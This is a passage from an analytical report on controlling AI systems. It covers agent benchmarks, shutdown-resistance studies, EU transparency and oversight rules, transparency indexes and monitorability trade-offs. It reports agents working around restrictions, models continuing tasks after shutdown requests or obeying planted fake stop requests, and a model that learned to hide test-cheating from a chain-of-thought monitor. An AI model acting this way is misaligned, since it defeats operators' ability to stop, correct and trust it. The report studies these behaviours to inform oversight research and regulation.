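OpenClaw, an open-source agent, failed 63% of the tasks when running on GPT-5.2. It failed 58% with publicly available safety add-ons and 59% with a system that chooses add-ons automatically. On tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, the failure rates were 93%, 90% and 91% respectively. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then made progress towards the forbidden goal another way.

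The small improvement may not be due to the add-ons. The plain agent had 15 minutes per session and up to eight retries, while the versions with add-ons had 10 minutes and five retries, so they had less opportunity to do anything forbidden. It is also unclear how many failures involve ignoring an order, because the builders generated candidate tasks with known techniques for getting models to misbehave, and an agent can fail by accepting a bad request. Running every task with and without the control signal would show how much the signal changes the agent's behavior.

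The failure rate also leaves out the second half of the definition, so an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score of zero. Li and colleagues propose a separate control layer that would check every action before it takes effect, but they haven't built one, so they can't yet use ControlBench to test whether it would work.

### Asking a model to shut down

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the best-known shutdown experiment, by Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, each was told that requesting the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rates fell to 2% for o3, 0%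 for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence that people couldn't shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. There was only one task, it involved no serious harm, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model. Researchers at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to comply, even when they also told the model that a newer system would replace it. This suggests that the models were trying to finish an assignment under conflicting instructions rather than to survive.

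That is a good reply to anyone who sees a survival instinct in the results, but it is less reassuring to an operator, because a model that works around a shutdown to finish its task is still running. Thorstad's point about a single model also holds only when the models are explicitly told to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. An operator in an emergency may not have written the ideal prompt beforehand.

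A much larger experiment addresses the objection that this was a single task. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off recordings of agents and developers at work, inserted a request to stop and recorded the model's next response. They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from the authorised operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of the tests based on software repairs, 3.6% of those based on command-line tasks and 1.4% of those based on real developers' sessions.

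The researchers ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. They also hid fake stop requests in files and data that the models read during a task. Obeying these requests counts as a mistake. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Ignored a real request, with signature check | Ignored a real request, without it | Obeyed a hidden fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
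| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check the sender, a model that stops readily for its operator may also stop for a stranger. Gemini 3.1 Pro would score well on a shutdown test that counts only ignored requests, although a line of text in a data file could usually halt it. The signature may not fully explain the better results in the first column, because the instructions that came with it also told the models which responses were available, including how to stop. The DeepMind result suggests that telling them this could make a large difference by itself.

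In 60.8% of the failures in the developers' sessions, the model checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine and still didn't stop. Kimi K3, for example, postponed a shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. In 18.5% of the failures in those sessions that the researchers could classify, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing, so not all of these failures are resistance.

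In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) used a game about marshmallows to try to measure both whether a user can stop a model and whether a user can exploit it. In one version, waiting earns a larger reward but the user orders the model to take a marshmallow now, so obeying shows that a user can exploit it. In the other, taking a marshmallow earns a larger reward but the user orders the model to wait, so obeying shows that a user can stop it. Each of twelve models played each version 20 times. Seven mostly obeyed both orders, and two mostly disobeyed both. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 seemed stoppable without being exploitable.

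But those two models waited in all 40 of their games. A model that always waits, whatever the user says, would get the same result. Running the game without any order would help rule this out. The sample is also small, since 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate as low as 83%.

All these tests depend on the model's cooperation. Biyani and colleagues point out that theirs would give a perfect score to a model that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop. They also recorded only one response to each request and blocked any commands the model proposed, so a reply agreeing to stop doesn't show that the system would have stayed off. An operator who can cut off a model's access to its tools doesn't need the model's agreement. A test of that ability would measure the time from the operator's order to the model's last action, and count the actions it took in between.

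## Standards, legal duties and disclosure scores

Most regulators and standards bodies ask developers to document their systems, though they could require them to run any of the tests described so far and reach a set result. The best-known transparency score for AI companies also measures what the companies publish. The value of a pass depends on what the assessor examined, who the assessor was, whether a minimum result was required, and whether the result concerned the network itself.

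### Voluntary standards

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association IEEE, grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 to 5, with a separate level for each of several groups, including users, bystanders and accident investigators. For users, written instructions earn a low level, and a function that answers questions such as "Why did you do that?" earns a higher one. No level is compulsory, because the appropriate level depends on the risks of the application.

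The lender could raise its level by giving clerks a button that explains refusals. If the button used feature ablation, it would report that neither the applicant's income nor her debt made any difference. The scale mostly concerns which explanations a system offers, so a button that gives misleading explanations could earn the same level as a good one.

Also in 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI. A system should give reasons for its outputs, and its audience should be able to understand those reasons. The reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. NIST calls the third principle explanation accuracy, which means the same as faithfulness. But NIST sets no formula or pass mark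 for it, so two developers could both claim to follow the principle based on tests that contradict each other.

Two newer international documents are closer to reference works. ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information people may need about an AI system, according to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025). ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers objectives and approaches for explaining models. An official Luxembourg overview, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), lists both among the major published standards. A developer can use them to decide what to disclose and which methods to try, but they don't give an assessor criteria for failing a model.

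### Seven documents, no common meaning

In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents, including the EU's AI Act, guidelines from an EU expert group, and IEEE 7000, a standard for ethical design processes that is separate from IEEE 7001. They drew up 24 criteria, such as whether a document relates transparency to training data or names regulators as an audience. At least two team members read each document and marked every criterion as met, not met or unclear. A larger group settled disagreements.

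No two of the seven documents had fully compatible ideas of transparency. All seven call for information to reach users, but only four clearly mention testing and auditing organisations, and only two clearly mention regulators. The AI Act met the most criteria, 21 of 24.

That figure measures breadth. None of the criteria specifies how an assessor should check an explanation or how good the explanation has to be, so a document could meet all 24 without requiring any testing. Two of the seven come closer to measurement. A German specification, VDE SPEC 90012, grades products against indicators but deliberately sets no minimum. A guideline from the Fraunhofer research institute calls for measurable targets specific to each application.

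### What Articles 13 and 14 require

The AI Act places its main transparency duties on providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name. Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known limitations and risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe the technical means of explaining the output. When a lender uses such a system, these instructions are for the lender, and a loan applicant has to rely on her separate rights to an explanation.

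Article 13 is unusual in specifying a result that people could test. An assessor could give the instructions to some clerks and ask them to predict the model's decisions. Suppose the instructions for the old loan model stated that low income and high debt lead to refusal. Either one is enough for a refusal, but a clerk might think it takes both. She would then wrongly predict approval for applicants with only one problem, which covers two of the four combinations of income and debt. The Act doesn't require this test or set a score that would count as transparent enough.

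Article 14, as reproduced by the data-protection consultancy DATUREX, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. They must also be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The article's only numerical requirement is that at least two people generally have to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it.

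*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle human oversight requirements. An inspector can confirm that an override button works by pressing it. To find out whether clerks press it at the right time, the inspector has to run an experiment, for example by mixing wrong recommendations with correct ones in the clerks' normal work and counting how many of each they overrule.

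Such an experiment has to be fairly large. To support a claim, at the usual 95% confidence level, that clerks catch more than 80% of errors, they would have to catch 14 out of 14. For a claim of more than 90%, they would have to catch 29 out of 29. If they missed any, the test would need more cases. Clerks who know about the test may also be more careful than usual. The result applies only to the combination of clerks, model and screen layout tested, so the lender would have to repeat the test after changing any of them.

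### Unfinished standards and postponed duties

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them for areas that include transparency and human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. A harmonised standard could therefore set a procedure and a numerical threshold for deciding whether a system is transparent enough.

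The first harmonised standard to reach that stage does neither. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* reports that the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 on 19 October 2026. The standard covers quality management, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that following it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17. A quality management system consists of a company's procedures for things like testing and record-keeping, so a provider could have excellent procedures even if nobody understands its network.

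The standards that matter more for control are the three parts of EN 18229, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Portail Qualité listed all three as under development in July 2026. Part 2, on transparency, will contain requirements as well as guidance, but StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* notes that it isn't specific to any sector. Part 3, on oversight, went out for public comment in Germany until 7 October. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has headings for automation-bias testing, the time people have to react, overriding and reversing a decision, and moving the system to a safe state. These are close to the abilities researchers test in agents. No heading mentions a pass mark, although a clause could still contain one.

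Outsiders have limited influence on what those clauses contain. DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft of Part 3 from €105.20. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI standards could skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. They will then deal with comments in the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Someone who objected that a draft had no minimum might therefore see it published unchanged. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how these organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

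The delay to the standards also helped to delay the law. Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a week before that date. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates are fixed, so providers will have to comply even if the standards are still unfinished.

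Older systems may be exempt from the duties. According to Legal 500, a high-risk system already in service when the duties begin comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though a separate rule covers systems meant for public authorities. A lender that introduced its model in November 2027 could keep using it for years without meeting Article 13 or 14. The lender would also have a reason to avoid significant redesigns, even ones that would make the model easier to understand or correct.

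### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) revised its 100 indicators for the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Each indicator is a question about disclosure, with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. Of the 100, 34 cover the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

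The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted their own transparency reports. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected public information themselves, using AI agents to help with the search and checking everything the agents found. They then scored each company out of 100 against the indicators. Companies could also clarify their practices and add to their disclosures, so the final scores partly reflect information that the Index prompted them to publish.

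| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored highest in 2025, with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The 2025 edition was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it.

The averages give a poor picture of the trend because the method changed. Much of the rise in 2024 came from letting companies submit reports for the first time, and on average they revealed new information on 16.6 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) then changed the questions and set a stricter standard for several of them.

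They also added four companies. The published figures imply that DeepSeek and Alibaba scored about 59 in total, and all four newcomers about 87. Without the newcomers, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so their arrival explains roughly half of the fall from 58. Some of the rest came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, though it is hard to tell how much of that drop comes from the stricter questions.

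One objection to the Index is that it rewards paperwork. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies score considerably higher if they write their own reports and engage more with the researchers. A company can earn the same point for publishing its organisation chart or how much water it used in training as for disclosing who evaluated the model's risks. No indicator covers whether an explanation of the model's output is faithful or how quickly people can stop the model. OpenAI, for example, became more open about GPT-6 Astra by publishing that the model had become harder to monitor.

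Outsiders nevertheless need some of the paperwork for their own tests. The Index scores companies on whether they publish the code and prompts needed to repeat their evaluations, and whether they measure the overlap between training data and test questions. No company adequately disclosed that overlap. Results on these few items would be more useful to an independent tester than the total score, because a company could get most of the other points and still leave its evaluations impossible to check.

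### What other assessments measure

Academic methods for assessing transparency also rely on documents. *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Karanxha and Ofem, 2025) reviewed 28 studies that proposed or applied such a method. Nine used checklists, five relied on expert judgement, four used surveys and six produced an index, score or rating. One of the scores rates the amount, freshness and accuracy of documentation.

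The remaining four judged transparency from the output of explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME. This relies heavily on the tools, even though LIME's explanation for the loan applicant depended on how far from her application it sampled.

Only six of the 28 studies involved the people who would use or depend on the assessment. The studies earned just 46% of the available marks for comparing their methods with others, so there is little evidence on which method works best. Karanxha and Ofem found only four studies that traced their criteria to specific legal provisions. Their legal counts are rough, because they report in one place that 19 studies refer to a legal or ethical framework and in another classify 24 by how closely each follows one.

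The review examined 542 of nearly 60,000 search results and left out studies that dealt only with explainability, which excludes most of the research on faithfulness. It is therefore better evidence of what people do under the name of transparency assessment than of what they could do. Researchers who assess transparency and those who study faithfulness seem to have little to do with each other.

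### Why there is no official minimum

| Instrument | Who checks | Minimum | What a pass shows about the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | developer or outside assessor | levels 0 to 5, none compulsory | which explanations the system offers |
| NIST's principles | nobody in particular | none | nothing by itself |
| ISO/IEC 12792 and TS 6254 | nobody in particular | none | nothing by itself |
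| Articles 13 and 14 | the provider, for a credit model | no figure for transparency | that the provider judged it sufficient |
| EN 18286 | provider or auditor | none for the network | nothing; it covers procedures |
| Transparency Index | university researchers | none | what the company has disclosed |

None of these instruments sets a minimum for faithfulness or monitorability, though the unfinished parts of EN 18229 could still set one for high-risk systems. Monitorability matters most for general-purpose reasoning models, which come under a different chapter of the Act. Legal 500 lists the duties in that chapter as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but the Act sets no numerical threshold for monitorability.

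To set a figure for faithfulness, a regulator would have to choose a metric and fix every detail of it. Suppose a rule capped an explanation's infidelity at 0.1. The loan applicant's Shapley attribution would fail if the tester only reset one feature at a time, and pass if at least three trials in eight reset both features. A list of zeros would pass if fewer than about one trial in six reset both. If the rule left that proportion open, the lender could get either explanation approved by choosing it.

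A rule that set a minimum monitorability score would have to specify both the monitor and the test, because the score depends on both. The test would also need enough usable questions for each new model, and according to the August 2026 critique, OpenAI's suite may not have enough. A law that named a particular test could be out of date before it took effect.

Sector-neutral standards make it harder to set a figure, because an error that is tolerable in a film recommendation may be intolerable in a diagnosis. A standard could instead set the same procedure for everyone and let each sector's regulator choose the figure. Companies would still have a reason to resist, because a regulator could fail them for missing the figure, whereas they can usually fix incomplete documentation by writing more.

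These obstacles are much smaller for human oversight. An assessor doesn't need a theory of faithfulness to measure how long a system keeps acting after an order to stop, or how many planted errors the clerks overrule. Nobody yet knows what results are normal, so regulators could first prescribe the tests and make providers publish the results, then set the minimum once enough results are available. Part 3 of EN 18229 would suit these tests because it already has headings for automation bias and overrides.

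## What transparency costs in performance

Before setting a minimum for transparency, a regulator would want to know how much performance models lose by meeting it. Models that make predictions from tables of data, as in most loan decisions, may lose almost nothing. Language models do lose performance, but researchers have measured the loss mostly on small models, and its size depends on how they measure transparency.

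### Models that fit on an index card

In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement written for regulators, Rudin argues that for many high-stakes decisions a model can be easy to understand without being less accurate, contrary to what many people assume. She separates raw data, such as pixels and sound, from tabular data, which would fit in a spreadsheet. Complex models do better on raw-data problems, which usually have a definite answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. Tabular problems often have uncertain outcomes, such as whether someone released from prison will commit another crime. For these, Rudin says, recent algorithms can find models that are as accurate as deep learning and small enough to fit on an index card.

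One of Rudin's examples is 2HELPS2B, which her lab developed with neurologists. Doctors give a critically ill patient points for features of the patient's brain recording, and a short table converts the total into a risk of seizure. Rudin says it is as accurate as any black box that anyone could build from the same data. Her other example is a 2018 competition, held by the credit-scoring company FICO and several partners, to predict loan defaults from credit histories. The organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because they didn't think an accurate interpretable model was possible. According to Rudin, newer algorithms have since produced models for that dataset that fit on an index card and are as accurate as deep learning.

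A simple model can be as accurate as a complex one partly because the data can't predict every outcome. Suppose 30 of every 100 borrowers with high debt default because of events missing from their files, such as an illness. A one-line rule predicting that every high-debt borrower will repay is right 70% of the time, and no model that uses only the files, not even a deep network, can expect to do better on new borrowers.

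Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, discuss a more general version of Rudin's case, the Rashomon set argument. The Rashomon set contains every model that performs almost as well as the best one:

Rashomon set = all models with error ≤ lowest error + ε

Rudin expects this set to include at least one simple model for most tasks. Using that model would reduce accuracy by at most ε, which could still matter. If a lender decides a million applications a year, an ε of one percentage point allows 10,000 extra wrong decisions.

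A gap of that size is also easy to miss. On a test of 1,000 borrowers, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 75% of the time has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Rudin's statement gives no error rates for its examples, so a model described as "as accurate as" another could be slightly less accurate.

### Patterns that nobody can write down

Crook and colleagues find Rudin's account of the trade-off incomplete, though they don't reject her conclusion. They define the trade-off as the claim that, for some real-world tasks, improving a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable. Because the claim is only about some tasks, success on any number of loan datasets can't refute it.

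Crook and colleagues' main argument concerns hidden patterns, which are complicated combinations of inputs that predict the outcome but are hard to put into words. Rudin doubts that a deep network can use such patterns in a way that a well-designed simple model can't. Crook and colleagues point out that researchers spent decades trying to recognise images and process language with features designed by hand or derived by simple general-purpose methods, with inadequate results. Networks that learned their own features then did much better, even on tasks like language that people already understand intuitively. This history is decent evidence, though not proof, that no simple model would do as well.

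The reply is weaker where it defends explanations added after training, which Rudin considers untrustworthy. Crook and colleagues cite heat-map methods that pass the model-randomisation check, but passing that check proves little. They argue more convincingly that an incomplete explanation can expose a fault, such as a classifier's reliance on something irrelevant.

The two sides hardly disagree about loan data. The reply's examples of hidden patterns come from images, language and strategic games, and Rudin accepts that computer vision and language generation benefit from very complex models. But she claims that readable deep networks can match black boxes in vision. Her example, ProtoPNet, identifies a sparrow by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of typical sparrows and adding up the similarity scores. A person can see which parts the network compared and how much each comparison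 counted, but not why it scored two wings as similar, so its reasoning is only partly readable.

### Why language is different

A borrower's file leaves out most of what will determine whether she repays, but a passage of text often contains what a language model needs to predict the next word. If a contract names the borrower on page 1 and again on page 30, only a model that can keep track of her will predict the second mention correctly. Extra complexity therefore keeps improving a language model's predictions long after it would have stopped helping on loan data. Crook and colleagues think that language models learned to write coherent text as they grew because the larger ones could learn subtle dependencies that are difficult to state simply.

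No known simple model, such as one that fits on an index card, comes close to a language model at writing English. This limits the reach of Rudin's proposal, which would have regulators ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be built for the task. A developer of a general-purpose language model could easily claim that exception.

A lender might still use a language model without giving it the whole decision. In a concept bottleneck, the model would only read an applicant's letters and fill in the two facts for the loan formula. A clerk could check the facts and the formula, even if she couldn't follow how the model got the facts from the letters.

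### Networks built to be readable

A concept bottleneck loses accuracy when the list of concepts leaves out something useful. Suppose a lender's bottleneck has only two concepts, low income and high debt, and 100 applicants have neither. Ten of them have irregular pay, and 8 of those 10 will default, while the other 90 applicants will repay. A network that can use irregular pay refuses all 10 and makes 2 mistakes. The bottleneck can't distinguish those 10 from the rest, so it approves all 100 and makes 8 mistakes.

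The lender could close the gap by adding "irregular pay" to the list, but would then have to label it in the training data. Leakage through the values for income and debt can also close the gap, but it makes the model less transparent. A fair measure of the performance lost to transparency therefore has to include the accuracy that models lose when developers restrict leakage.

In November 2025 OpenAI published another approach, which makes the network's connections simple enough to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has just a few connections.

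To measure how readable these models are, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they removed as many parts of the network as they could while keeping its error at a fixed level, then counted the connections left. Removing a part meant freezing it at its average value. Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections.

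Some of these circuits can be used to predict a model's behavior. One estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

The 16-fold figure compares models that predict equally well, so it leaves out the extra computing that a sparse model needs to reach that level. Gao and colleagues call their models extremely inefficient to train and use, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. One reason may be that each training step calculates an update for every weight, then resets all but the largest weights to zero, which leaves only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

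Transparency also reduces capability if the total number of weights stays the same, because setting more of them to zero shrinks the circuits but worsens the predictions. Adding more weights while keeping the same number of nonzero ones shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions, so a developer can gain some transparency by using a larger network. But the researchers have had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. People also have to read the circuits, and the team spent about a working day on each of three, which they had chosen because they looked simple.

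Gao and colleagues are also trying to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with translators between the two at every layer. A company could then keep using the dense model and study the sparse copy. This would avoid most of the performance loss, but people would have to trust that the copy works the same way as the original. The results so far are preliminary.

### The monitorability tax

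Reasoning models already write text that people can read, so most of the sacrifice lies in keeping that text informative. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, describe this sacrifice as a "monitorability tax", which can mean using a slightly weaker model or more computation for each answer.

The model is weaker because its developers give up the option of penalising it during training whenever a monitor flags its reasoning. This penalty is tempting because reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating. In 2025, researchers used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model that was learning to program and had discovered two ways to cheat on its tests. The monitor caught 95% of this cheating when it saw the chain of thought as well as the actions, but 60% when it saw only actions and outputs.

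The researchers tried this penalty on a less advanced model. Early in training, the penalised model produced more honest solutions than an unpenalised one and cheated no more often. Later it still cheated at a significant rate, but it had learned to write harmless-looking reasoning, so the monitor caught almost none of the cheating. A developer who does not penalise the chain of thought avoids this but gives up the early improvement.

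The tax exists partly because developers can't tell when to stop training. In the experiment, the researchers could detect cheating independently by undoing the model's changes to the tests and rerunning them. Baker and colleagues point out that if such a check worked for every task, developers could stop training before the reasoning became misleading and have a better model that was just as safe.

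Another option is to leave training unchanged and use the monitor afterwards, discarding any flagged answer and generating another. This can take a lot of computation. Midway through training, the unpenalised model often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts.

The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that developers might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its chain of thought much harder to read. It gives no figures for how much capability loss is acceptable. It also says that other considerations may override its advice, so a company could endorse the brief without ever giving up performance for transparency.

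The other way to pay is with computing, by using the smaller, longer-reasoning models that Guan and colleagues found easier to monitor. The cost of an answer is roughly the number of weights the model uses multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it writes. Suppose a large model uses 100 billion weights and writes 500 tokens, while a small one uses 20 billion, writes 4,000 and is just as accurate. Then

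extra cost = (20 × 4,000) / (100 × 500) − 1 = 0.6

so the easier model to monitor costs 60% more to run. If it needed fewer than 2,500 tokens, it would be cheaper than the large model and there would be no tax on this measure. But its users would probably wait longer, and in the first case the monitor would have eight times as much reasoning to read.

### Capability and monitorability

*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, by Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, tested in February 2026 whether models always become harder to monitor as they become more capable, which would make a trade-off between transparency and performance unavoidable. It followed two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion weights, through training on maths, code, science and instruction-following. The relationship between capability and monitorability was weak and varied with the model and the task. On maths tests, for instance, it was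 positive for the smaller model and negative for the larger.

A weak correlation between transparency and performance doesn't rule out a trade-off. An ordinary training run may be far from the best possible combination of the two, in which case a better choice of data could improve both. Developers face a trade-off only once they have made the improvements that sacrifice neither.

Instruction-following data may be one of those improvements. The researchers added it after training models on everything else. The larger model's best average monitorability score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 for a version trained without the data. For the smaller model, the scores were 0.57 and 0.42. However, the models with the extra stage trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800, so the data may not account for the whole difference. When the smaller model trained only on instruction-following, its performance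 fell substantially.

Another experiment did find a trade-off. The researchers trained the smaller model on maths with different limits on response length. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens made the model slightly more capable but lowered its average monitorability from 0.36 to 0.29. More than half of the decline came from the coding tests, and the score on general questions barely changed. Allowing longer responses during training may therefore make a model less transparent. This is compatible with the finding by Guan and colleagues that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, because they varied how long a finished model reasons.

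### Building monitoring into the network

Methods that depend on written reasoning look risky now that GPT-6 Astra can do so much without it. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, propose a network divided into labelled compartments. A general "commander" would pass each token to an ordinary module or to specialist modules for dangerous subjects such as virology and hacking. The commander would also have labelled parts for skills such as deception and long-term planning. A monitor would record which parts the network used and raise an alarm over worrying combinations, such as virology together with evading detection.

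The monitor wouldn't need the model to write anything down, and reading these records should take little compute. But Watts and Sokol haven't built the network, so the figures in their argument have quite different kinds of support.

| Cost | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Having a language model read the chain of thought | 20% of running costs in some cases | reported by OpenAI |
| Capability lost through compartments | about 6% | borrowed from SGTM, an earlier method tested on small models |
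| Capability loss that would support the idea | ideally under 10% | target for a proposed experiment |
| Running costs saved by using only some modules | no figure | expectation based on similar networks |

The 6% may be too low an estimate for this design. SGTM confines knowledge to one part of a network so that developers can remove it. Watts and Sokol also want to confine planning and the ability to model other people's thoughts, which a model needs for ordinary work such as negotiating or teaching. Separating those skills could hurt performance more than separating virology. They acknowledge that sending each token to only one specialist module would give the clearest signal but might weaken planning, while letting modules share information would help performance but blur the signal.

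Watts and Sokol also expect that if early experiments show a large loss of performance, developers will be able to reduce it. They admit that this is hard to disprove without substantial work by AI companies. They would reconsider if small test models were much less capable even in the versions designed to protect performance. For now, the design is a reasonable candidate for an experiment, but nobody can say how much performance it would lose.

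### A frontier that moves with the metric

A performance–transparency frontier consists of the models that nobody can improve on in one respect without losing something in the other. The cost of requiring a minimum transparency *m* is

cost(*m*) = best performance of any model − best performance of a model with transparency of at least *m*

Suppose the lender tries five models and measures their transparency in two ways. It asks clerks to predict each model's decisions and auditors to find faults that testers have planted.

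| Model | Correct decisions | Decisions clerks predict | Planted faults auditors find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index-card formula | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| Sparse network | 81% | 60% | 80% |
| Concept bottleneck | 82% | 85% | 50% |
| Reasoning model | 83% | 75% | 15% |
| Dense network | 84% | 55% | 20% |

If the lender measures transparency by the clerks' predictions, the sparse network isn't on the frontier, because the concept bottleneck is both more accurate and easier to predict. If it uses the planted faults instead, the sparse network is on the frontier, but the reasoning model drops off because the dense network beats it on both accuracy and transparency. The reasoning model's text helps clerks predict its decisions but contains little information about the faults.

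The choice of measure also changes how much accuracy the lender loses. With a minimum of 75%, it loses one point under the clerks' measure, because it can use the reasoning model, and three points under the auditors' measure, because the best model that passes is the sparse network.

Real measurements have the same problem. Gao and colleagues counted connections in circuits for particular tasks, but a weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead, and finds that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models. It also counts weights of zero as trivially explained, so a network with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 would be 99.9% explained before anyone examined it. The share of nonzero weights that people can explain is therefore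 more informative.

GPT-6 Astra's monitorability fell when monitors read only the chain of thought but rose when they saw only actions and answers, so whether the model became less transparent depends on the metric. If Baker and colleagues had measured transparency by how rarely the monitor raised an alarm, the model that learned to hide its cheating would have seemed both more capable and more transparent.

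The table gives each model's accuracy when it works alone, but the lender's clerks can correct the concept bottleneck. If they fixed a quarter of its mistakes and left its correct decisions alone, its accuracy would rise from 82% to 86.5%, ahead of the dense network. If they also overturned one in 20 of its correct decisions, its accuracy would fall to 82.4%. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, people who could see how a model worked were no better at catching its large mistakes, so the lender would need to test its own clerks before counting on the gain.

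## The argument that control should come before performance

Knowing how much performance a model loses by becoming easier to control doesn't settle whether the loss is worth it. One approach is to treat control as a benefit like any other and weigh it against performance. The alternative is the priority of control, the rule that nobody should build or use a model below a set minimum of control, however well it performs. The argument for this rule has four premises:

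1. Performance tests miss some serious failures.
2. People who can understand, challenge, correct and stop a model can find those failures and repair them.
3. Some of the harm from such failures is impossible to undo.
4. Control is harder to add once a model is built or in use.

If all four are true, a developer can't safely release a model first and make it controllable after something goes wrong, so the model should have to meet a minimum standard of control before release. Different people defend different parts of this argument, and some of them reject the conclusion.

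### Failures that performance tests miss

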